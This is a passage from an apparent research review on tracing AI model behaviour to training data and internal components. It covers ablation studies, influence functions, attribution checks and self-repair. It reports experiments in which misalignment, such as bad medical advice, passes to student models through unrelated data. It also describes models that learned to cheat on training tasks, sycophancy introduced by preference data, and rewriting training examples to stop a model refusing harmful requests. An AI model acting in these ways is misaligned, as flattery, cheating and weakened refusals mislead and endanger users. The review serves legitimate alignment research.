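Kutasov and colleagues think this is ethical reasoning, and the drop from 15% to 3% on the test supports them. But ethical reasoning does not fully explain the audit results, because the larger set of dilemmas apparently contained the same kind of reasoning and its effect still did not carry over to the audit. The advice set also differs from the dilemmas in its subjects, chat format and amount of editing.

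Claude produced the advice examples in several steps, and the researchers tested the editing by making new versions of the set with one step left out. Without the step that improved the users' questions, misaligned behaviour was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should act), the rate was 19%, close to the original model's 22%. Both versions contain advice about the same kinds of dilemma, so the subject alone did very little to reduce misaligned behaviour.

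### Format as well as content

Removing a source from the training data removes its format as well as its subject matter. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on research articles about biological solutions to engineering problems, such as materials modelled on silk. They then asked it how likely biological and synthetic approaches were to succeed, and subtracted the average probability for synthetic approaches from the average for biological ones. Before fine-tuning, the model scored −0.141, a preference for synthetic approaches.

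Training on the plain text of the articles raised the score by 0.133, to −0.008. Training on questions and answers generated from the articles raised it by 0.243, to +0.102. By this measure, the difference between the two formats (0.110) was almost as large as the entire effect of the plain text.

The comparison is rough, though. Within one training run, the score varied between −0.052 and +0.063 after its initial rise, a range as wide as the gap between the two formats. The standard mixture of both formats also has two different scores in the same results table, +0.082 and +0.028. The questions differ from the articles in content as well as format, because they require the model to extract mechanisms and apply them to new problems. A set of questions and answers on an unrelated subject would show how much of the shift is related to biology.

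Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned facts about Claude's constitution better from plain documents than from conversations containing the same information, although the difference was less clear for open-ended questions about values.

### Political slant in the corpus and in the model

Showing that a model's politics resemble those of its training data is much cheaper than retraining it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for Pythia 12B, Falcon2 11B and OLMo 3 7B. They classified samples of each model's training text and found between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents. They also scored the text and the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For the text, the score was

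> stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

The models' stances were measured from their repeated answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. These stances correlated with those in the text at 0.88, and most of the base models already showed the pattern before fine-tuning.

This correlation is strong, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the text were different. The pretraining corpora had very similar stances, so the correlation mainly shows that the models favour the same *issues* as the text, such as environmental protection, and not how the effects of a left-leaning corpus and a right-leaning one would differ. It also doesn't show which documents matter. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents were clearly left- or right-leaning, and a model might pick up its views from the other 95%, for instance from the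 way news reports and encyclopaedias describe a policy.

A removal experiment could test whether left-leaning training documents contribute to a model's political stance. In the sample of OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, 18,196 documents leaned left and 10,260 leaned right. Removing 7,936 left-leaning documents, only 1.7% of the sample, would balance the two. A researcher could train one model on the balanced corpus and another on a corpus with the same number of neutral documents on the same subjects removed instead. If only the first model moved to the right of the original, the left-leaning documents would be responsible for at least part of the original model's stance.

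*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo 2 32B for phrases from the model's responses to moral questions. Matches were sparse and occurred more in the reasoning than in the final decisions. Even a close match would show only that the model and a document use the same words. The model might have learned its verdict from other documents and might have given the same one if it had been trained without that text.

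Some of the models needed for a removal experiment already exist. The models Magnusson and colleagues released with *DataDecide* include some trained on Dolma, a public collection of web text, books and other sources, and some trained on Dolma without Reddit. They tested the models on general benchmarks, but anyone could compare the probabilities the two groups of models give to "Reading a friend's messages is wrong" and "Reading a friend's messages is fine". This would be a natural first test of where a model's social norms come from, because Reddit is full of arguments about everyday behaviour.

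### Small runs in place of large ones

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model twice, so developers usually test changes to the data on smaller "proxy" models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how this worked for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for any one token. The company tried each change on a series of models that use between about 0.3 and 6 billion parameters per token. It measured the change by its effect on the loss, which is the model's error in predicting held-out text:

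> compute efficiency = computation the old recipe needs to reach a given loss / computation the new recipe needs

A value of 1.10 means the old recipe would need 10% more computation to match the new one. Reflection disregarded changes of less than 5% because random variation between runs could produce them. It also found little signal in models that use fewer than 0.5 billion parameters per token.

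Small runs can also misrepresent how often a model is trained on each document. Beam was trained on its code data 2.3 times over, on average. A small model trained on a fiftieth as many tokens would get through less than a twentieth of the code, and none of it twice, so small runs could not be used to measure the harm of repeating a small but excellent source. Reflection therefore shrank every source in proportion, so that each model in the series repeated it about as often as Beam would.

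For midtraining, Reflection tested each new source by mixing it half and half with an established mixture. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the effect may not shrink proportionally when the source makes up only 2% of the data. The proportion problem in *AgentAlign* applies here too.

The evidence on whether small runs predict large ones is mixed. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on each of their 25 corpora. In about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at one billion, compared with 50% expected by chance. Results on some benchmarks were much harder to predict, including SocialIQA, which tests common sense about social situations and is probably the closest of their benchmarks to moral judgement.

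Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can change which of two datasets produces the better model. They trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on a web corpus and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. The original corpus produced the better model at one learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did at a slightly higher one.

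They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If *η* is the learning rate, the loss changes by roughly

> change in loss ≈ −*aη* + *bη*²

Here *a* measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text, and *b* measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose corpus A has *a* = 2 and *b* = 20, and corpus B has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 5. A looks better at a learning rate of 0.01, where it lowers the loss by 0.018 compared with 0.0145 for B, but B looks better at 0.05, where it lowers the loss by 0.0625 compared with 0.05 for A.

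At very low learning rates the second term hardly matters. When Wang and colleagues trained the small model at such rates on 23 corpora, its ranking of the corpora correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a one-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each corpus. Comparing corpora with settings tuned for each is right for a developer who wants to choose the best data, but someone trying to explain an existing model should keep the settings its developers used.

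Both studies stop at one billion parameters, far below the size of current leading models. Beam reached the loss that the smaller models predicted, but Reflection did not train a second full-size model on the sources it had rejected, so nobody knows whether each decision was right. Loss is also a poor guide to values, because a model could become much more willing to approve of lying without predicting web pages noticeably better or worse. A proxy model may also be too small to show the behaviour at all. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* needed extra practice with multiple-choice questions before the test.

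### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A researcher who removes training data by topic assumes that the text responsible for a behaviour is recognisably about that behaviour. This assumption can fail, as it does in "subliminal learning", first reported in 2025. A teacher model with some trait, such as a love of owls, writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls, although the data contain no references to owls.

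Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give one narrow kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. Student models, which started from the same original model, then learned from the teachers' responses to harmless prompts. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time on average. The rate rose to 25.6% for students trained on a teacher's solutions to maths problems, and to 57.6% for students trained on its responses to a broad range of prompts. The maths data contained no medical text, so removing such text could not reveal the cause.

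In another experiment, the teacher did not write the text at all. The student read responses by a different model and learned to match the probabilities that its own teacher gave to each next token. This allowed Askin and colleagues to vary the teacher and the text separately, using two versions of Qwen3 14B, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on summaries about sport:

| Teacher | Text by the medical model | Text by the sports model |
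|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports model | 12.8% | 16.4% |

The percentages are average rates of misaligned answers. Changing the author of the text changed the rate by less than 4 points, while changing the teacher changed it by 35 to 40. Most of the effect therefore came from the teacher's probabilities, and ablating the text would miss it.

It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect in open models depends heavily on the adapter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then asked it for its favourite animal. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the figure was 1.0% with an adapter of rank 2, 50.4% with rank 32 and 10.3% with rank 512. Across the animals they tested,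 the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, which contained the sentence "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" throughout the student's training. Without that prompt, the rank-32 model mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues found that switching the adapter off at only the "Qwen" tokens removed most of the effect, and switching it on at only those tokens restored most of it.

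These results make it less likely that hidden traits spread widely through pretraining, where developers train all the weights on text from many sources. They don't rule it out for fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA adapters, so their results may have the same limits, but LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models. Earlier experiments reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose methods are not public. Askin and colleagues cite a study of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Filtering out the episodes of cheating did not remove the misalignment that followed.

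A researcher who ablates model-written data should therefore keep track of which model wrote it and under what instructions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude wrote the best responses to the dilemmas under an instruction that the researchers then deleted. The owl-loving teacher wrote its numbers in a similar way. The visible ethical reasoning probably explains most of the improvement from 15% to 3%, but some of it could have come from subtler traces of the instruction. Training on responses with the same reasoning from an unrelated model would help separate the two effects.

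## Estimating the effect of training data without retraining

Retraining without a source shows what that source contributes as a whole. To find out which of its documents matter, a researcher would have to retrain the model once for each document, leaving that document out. Even a small fine-tuning set of 15,000 examples would take 15,000 runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, replace these runs with a calculation on the trained model.

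### From one removed example to a formula

The calculation treats removing an example as a special case of changing its weight. Training looks for the model weights *θ* that minimise the average loss over all *n* examples. Let *L*(*z*) be the loss on one example *z*, and suppose the researcher adds a small extra amount *ε* of it:

> minimise: average loss + *εL*(*z*)

At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. The extra term tilts the slope by *ε*∇*L*(*z*), where the gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists how fast the loss on *z* rises as each weight increases. The weights then shift by some amount Δ*θ* until the average loss slopes the other way by the same amount. Its slope changes by about *H*Δ*θ*, where *H* is the Hessian, a matrix recording how the slope in each direction changes as each weight moves. The two changes must cancel:

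> *H*Δ*θ* + *ε*∇*L*(*z*) ≈ 0, so Δ*θ* ≈ −*εH*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing *z* means setting *ε* to −1/*n*. Let *m* be a smooth score for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of "wrong" after a moral question. Its change is its own gradient multiplied by the shift in the weights. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give this derivation with the loss on a test example as *m*. For any *m*, the influence estimate is

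> change in *m* when *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*m*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the model gets worse at *z*, and removing *z* from the data lets the weights drift that way. *H*⁻¹ accounts for the other examples by making the drift small in directions that would make the model much worse at them and large in directions that would hardly affect them. ∇*m* converts the drift into a change in behaviour, and 1/*n* scales the result because *z* was only one of *n* examples.

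Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and rates every act *w*, and the loss is half the squared error. Training on four ratings of −6, −6, −6 and +2 gives *w* = −4. Retraining without the +2 gives −6, a change of −2. In the formula, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for the removed example is −4 − 2 = −6. Dividing by the four ratings gives an estimated change of −1.5. For this model with *n* training ratings, the estimate is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so with 1,000 ratings it would be only 0.1% too small.

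### Assumptions that fail in a large network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Developers usually stop training a network well before it reaches a minimum, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards. Where the loss is flat, the formula divides by zero.

The usual fix adds a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature is 0.001 and the damping is 0.1, the formula divides by 0.101 instead of 0.001, and the predicted drift shrinks about a hundredfold. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing an example and retraining. The true effect is also hard to measure, because it varies from one retraining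 run to another.

The Hessian's size is a separate problem, because it has one entry for every pair of weights, or 64 billion billion entries for an 8-billion-parameter model. The crudest approximation drops *H* and compares the two gradients directly. K-FAC, a more careful approximation, handles each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices.

### Training trajectories and random subsets

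A second family of methods follows the training run step by step and so doesn't need a minimum. If the model trained on *z* at one step, with learning rate *η*, then leaving *z* out of that step changes *m* by about

> *η* × ∇*m*ᵀ × [product of (*I* − *ηH*) over all later steps] × ∇*L*(*z*)

The product describes how later training shrinks the difference. If *η* times the curvature is 0.1 in some direction, each step removes a tenth of the remaining difference, so about 0.5% of the original difference is left after 50 steps.

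This formula describes plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight and carries momentum over from earlier steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the real effect of leaving examples out. At the lowest learning rates they tried, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B. At the highest rate for Llama, the corrected version's correlation was only 0.28. They measured the real effect by replaying one run with the same data order, so even a high correlation is weak evidence about a run with another seed.

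A third family learns the effects from examples. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear formula, a datamodel, that predicts each model's behaviour from the examples it was trained on. As *DM-MPPI* (2025), a paper on control systems, sets it out,

> predicted *m* = constant + sum of the coefficients of the examples in the subset

A positive coefficient means that including the example raises *m*. A penalty on large coefficients pushes most of them to zero, which assumes that only a few examples matter for any one prediction. The method doesn't need a Hessian, but it requires so much retraining that it is impractical for large models.

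### Testing estimates against retrained models

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the standard check on all three families. The researcher draws random subsets *S*₁ to *S*ₘ of the training data, all the same size, and trains a model on each. For each subset she also adds up the estimated contributions of the examples in it. The score for one query is then

> LDS = rank correlation, over the subsets, between the summed estimates and the retrained models' actual scores

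She averages this over many queries. A score of 1 means the estimates rank the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means they do not help predict the order. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 versions of GPT-2 for this test, each fine-tuned on a random half of a set of Wikipedia text.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the linear datamodeling score (LDS) using the expected score of the retrained models, averaged over training randomness. With only one run per subset, chance differences between runs limit the LDS that any method can reach. If these differences vary as much as the effects of the subsets do, even perfect estimates would reach a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71. The LDS also assumes that contributions add up, which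 *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out is false when examples work only in combination.

### What influential text has in common with the query

A good LDS shows that the estimates predict retraining, but it doesn't explain why the influential examples matter. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential examples contain the property that the query depends on. They removed every sentence with a given property, such as a particular grammatical construction, from a corpus, then trained one small GPT-2-style model on the full corpus and another on the rest. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, such as a test of whether the model prefers "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself". The removed sentences must have been necessary for these queries. The researchers then counted how many of the ten sentences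 with the highest influence estimates had the property.

To focus on the property, they ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version of a query minus their influence on the incorrect one. With the best approximation, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property for constructions like "there are few cars". The share was at most 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives, where BM25, a search method that only matches words, reached 100%. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, the share was 35% for a model trained on a mixed corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. These figures are far above chance, because the sentences about each fact competed with five million others. But for most properties, at least half of the top-ranked sentences lacked the property.

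Many of the others shared something else with the query. "The boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself", since it also links a pronoun to the boy. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% named both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Not all of these are clearly mistakes. The filter had also removed many sentences naming only one of the two, so the experiment doesn't show which kind taught the model the fact.

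The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether a moral answer can be traced to a moral regularity. Suppose a model outputs that reading a friend's private messages is wrong. The most influential documents might be judgements about privacy, stories about phones, or text in which "is wrong" is a common phrase. Only the first kind would suggest that the model learned something about privacy. Subtracting each document's influence on the same sentence ending in "is fine" would remove much of the effect of the phone stories, since both sentences mention messages, but not the effect of the phrase. To remove that too, one could subtract the same difference for a harmless act, such as reading a friend's favourite novel. Documents that still stood out would be better candidates, though someone would have to read them to see what they had in common.

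The training documents behind an output are harder to identify when many documents teach the same thing, as they do with moral norms. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts so that they knew which documents taught each one. They measured the share of those documents that each attribution method placed at the top of its ranking. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 90% to under 10% for TRAK, a widely used method, and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the query's wording reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero.

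Part of the trouble comes from the loss, because the gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. At 99% confidence, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without this factor. Once a model has learned a norm well, the documents that taught it may therefore produce only small gradients. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Removing the factor also helped in a test with real facts, in which they deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. For TRAK, the resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40%.

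### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Deletion worked much less well for a behaviour learned from many examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One example estimated to encourage abstention is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a response that declines to give one.

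The researchers took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and retrained the model after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts and rewriting the responses. They did the same with random examples. Deleting and upweighting had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses to abstain or to answer shifted the model's behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

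They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. Each cell gives the safety scores on the WildJailbreak and HarmBench benchmarks, in per cent. With the data unchanged, the scores were 79.2 and 84.1.

| Change | Examples estimated to encourage refusal | Examples estimated to discourage it | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78.4 / 82.5 | 78.4 / 82.5 | 76.3 / 80.6 |
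| Double the weight | 77.9 / 81.6 | 78.4 / 86.3 | 79.3 / 85.3 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 88.0 / 85.9 | 83.1 / 83.8 | 79.5 / 84.4 |
| Rewrite to oppose refusal | 33.4 / 41.6 | 47.1 / 58.4 | 34.6 / 63.1 |

Deleting examples from opposite ends of the ranking gave identical scores, and deleting random ones lowered safety slightly more. If the estimates had been accurate, scores should have fallen in the first column and risen in the second. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but it did not always matter which ones were rewritten. On WildJailbreak, teaching the model not to refuse worked almost as well with random examples (34.6%) as with those estimated to encourage refusal (33.4%).

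Luo and colleagues conclude that influence estimates find good places to intervene, even where reweighting has little effect. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the original data caused the behaviour. Rewriting an example trains the model on something new, so a strong effect doesn't show that the model learned anything from the *original* response. The failed deletions are more relevant to attribution. They may simply mean that the remaining 97.5% of the data produces the same behaviour, in which case no small set of examples is responsible for it.

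### Agreement between methods

The results also depend on the choice of method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or overlapping words. The researchers tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when word overlap was paired with embeddings. Gradient and embedding rankings were almost uncorrelated.

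Even the higher figures overstate how well the methods agree. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked documents in reverse order would count as a perfect predictor. The study has no retrained models, so it cannot establish which method is right. But if a researcher presents ten documents as the source of a moral answer, another kind of method would probably pick different ones.

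### Sycophancy and length in human feedback

Influence estimates are more useful when the question is narrow and the researcher can check the flagged examples by hand. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the comparisons used to train assistants. People choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to give the chosen one a higher score. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. If those people tend to favour long or flattering responses, the assistant may learn to write them.

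Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a second set, they reversed 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response, as rated by two language models. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each set and estimated how much each training comparison increased the model's loss on a separate validation set of comparisons. The validation set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic response.

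The paper measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reversed comparison gets a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one. Its method reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with at most 0.62 and 0.59 for the other scoring methods tested. A simple rule could achieve part of the length result. Every reversed label favours the longer response, so flagging all comparisons in which the longer response won would catch all the reversed ones. Based on the paper's figures for how common such comparisons are, that rule alone would reach an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.70.

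An AUC of 0.71 also leaves many false alarms. A threshold that caught 80% of the sycophantic reversals would flag about 500 of them, along with about 7,300 unaltered comparisons. Not all of the flags on unaltered comparisons would be errors, since the original labels are also biased. Four people, two of whom wrote the paper, re-judged comparisons from the unaltered data without seeing the labels. They disagreed with 47 of the 100 labels that the length estimates ranked as most harmful, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. The estimates do find doubtful labels, but disagreement about which response is more helpful doesn't prove that flattery caused the original choice.

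These results depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues validated with comparisons in which people had preferred the *longer* response, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost a perfect reversal (1 − 0.202 = 0.798). The training data and the reward model were the same, but labels that had counted as harmful now counted as helpful. With a validation set of short preferred responses from a different dataset, the AUC was 0.620. An influence estimate is always relative to a particular score *m*, and here the validation set defines that score. A researcher who wants to find the data behind "bad moral judgement" has to supply examples of good judgement, and her choice of examples will partly determine the answer.

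The researchers also reversed the labels with the most harmful estimates and retrained. In the sycophancy experiment, reversing 6.26% of labels raised accuracy on the less sycophantic validation set from 55.6% to 71.9%, but lowered accuracy on comparisons in which people had preferred the more sycophantic response from 74% to 68%. Some improvement on the less sycophantic set was expected because the researchers had also used it to choose the labels, and they did not compare the result with reversing random labels. In the length experiment, accuracy over both kinds of comparison combined went from about 47% to 49%, which is no better than chance. The retrained model rated short responses more favourably but did not get better at predicting what people prefer.

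All of this concerns the reward model, but an assistant's sycophancy may begin elsewhere. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. On posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong, the model validated the writer in 4.7% of responses after midtraining, 62.0% after fine-tuning on example conversations, and 52.1% after subsequent preference training. The preference data would therefore be the wrong place to look for the origin of this model's sycophancy. Training examples that cause sycophancy also may not look sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that picked up sycophantic agreement from a teacher model through preference data on neutral subjects.

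## Why removal effects mislead in large networks

Deleting a few training examples often changes little because the model can learn the same thing from other examples. Components can also compensate for one another within a single forward pass. When a researcher removes an attention head, later layers receive a different residual stream and produce different outputs, which can make up for part of the loss. The measured effect then understates what the head contributed to the intact model.

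### Direct and total effects

A head can raise the score of a word directly, because its output stays in the final residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Its direct effect is how far the word's score would fall if the head's output disappeared and every other component kept its normal output. Its total effect is how far the score falls when later components are free to react, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The difference is known as self-repair:

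> self-repair = direct effect − total effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have restored 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect the reverse, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it.

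In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the score of the most likely word, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late feed-forward layers normally lower that score, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was missing. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation.

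Researchers had already seen "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which rewards redundancy. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, yet it also shows self-repair, so dropout can't be the only cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether self-repair extends beyond factual prompts and whole layers. They removed single heads from models in several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, while the models processed general text, usually a million tokens. They focused on the 2% of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, later parts of the model restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the whole loss on others,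 so removing a useful head sometimes improved the prediction. A researcher therefore can't recover a head's direct effect by applying a fixed correction to the measured effect of removing it.

### Where the compensation comes from

Some of the compensation is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a model turns the final residual stream into word scores, it divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called LayerNorm (many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm). A head that helps predict the right word often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges everything that remains. If *S* is the size before removal and *S′* the size afterwards, Rushing and Nanda show that

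> change in score = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original score − (*S*/*S′*) × direct effect

This form assumes that the replacement value itself contributes nothing to the word's score.

Suppose a word has a score of 20, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and removing the head makes *S*/*S′* equal to 1.02. The 2% rescaling adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 and the missing head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.11, about a fifth of the head's direct effect.

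This matters less for a researcher who scores moral answers by the difference between "wrong" and "fine". If that difference is 1 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, the same rescaling adds only 0.02, and the difference falls by 0.49. The rescaling enlarges both words' scores, so most of the gain cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Elsewhere they describe 30% as LayerNorm's share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they warn that the figure is only a rough guide. The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small Pythia model, zero ablation shrank the residual stream on every token they examined, while resampling shrank it on 91%.

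Much of the rest comes from "erasure" neurons, which partly cancel what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama 7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, though it was not always the same neuron. In the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined. A researcher who wanted to disable the repair along with the head would need a different list of neurons for each prompt.

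Nobody knows why models develop the capacity to compensate for removed components, since they never lose components in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers refine a running guess at the next word. If an early head doesn't supply a piece of that guess, a later head may supply it because it is still missing from the residual stream. They found some heads that contribute less when their own output is already in the stream, which fits this idea. But induction heads don't seem to have such backups, and the idea explains little about computations that require several specialised heads in sequence.

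### Why zero effect is weak evidence

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how removing a part can change nothing. Suppose a component adds 2 to a score.

In erasure, a later part of the network always subtracts whatever the component added, so the score is 0 with or without the component.

In self-repair, a later part adds nothing while the component works and adds 2 if the component is missing, so the score is 2 either way.

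The component has a total effect of zero in both cases, but with self-repair it produces the whole score in the intact model. Ablation alone can't distinguish these cases from each other or from a component that never did anything. The researcher also has to look at the component's direct effect and at how later parts of the network change after the ablation.

The same problem arises without any reaction from later parts, when two components supply the same thing at the same time. Take a behaviour with a score of 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent:

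| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ |

If either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one at a time has no effect, so neither part gets any credit even though the behaviour depends on the pair. When both parts are needed, removing either one eliminates the behaviour, so each gets full credit and the effect is counted twice.

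The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit among the parts so that their shares always add up to the joint effect. A part's share is the average loss from removing it, taken over every order in which all the parts could be removed. With two parts, A and B, there are two orders. If either part is enough on its own, removing A causes a loss of 0 when A is removed first and 1 when it is removed second, for an average of ½. If both parts are needed, the losses are 1 and 0, which also average ½. The same is true of B, so the Shapley value does not distinguish the two cases.

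Subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect distinguishes cases where either part is enough from cases where both are needed. This difference, called the interaction, is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. But it doesn't show which part is responsible. A and B may both contribute in the intact model, or B may contribute only when A is missing. Both possibilities give the same results for every combination of removals, so telling them apart requires measuring B's direct effect in the intact model.

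Both kinds of dependence occur in real models. In the video adapters that Suri and colleagues studied, the other ranks could make up for the loss of the largest one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, removed two small parts that help a four-layer language model close an angle bracket. The intact model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547, which fell to 0.158 without one part, 0.243 without the other, and 0.046 without both.

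Whether the two parts appear to interact depends on the scale. In probability, the two single losses add up to 0.693, which is more than the probability the intact model started with. Removing both parts lowers the probability by only 0.501, so the interaction is −0.19, which suggests that the parts depend on each other. In log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the single losses are about 1.9 and 1.3 and the joint loss is 3.2, so the effects simply add up. Researchers who report an interaction should therefore say which scale they used, especially for moral verdicts, where some studies score probabilities and others score logits.

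### Predicting combinations that nobody has tried

A network with *n* components has 2*ⁿ* possible sets to remove. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ sets, far too many to test. Testing only pairs is feasible for those heads, which form 10,296 pairs, but the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion. Testing pairs would also miss some redundancy, because a behaviour that three parts can each produce would remain after the removal of any two.

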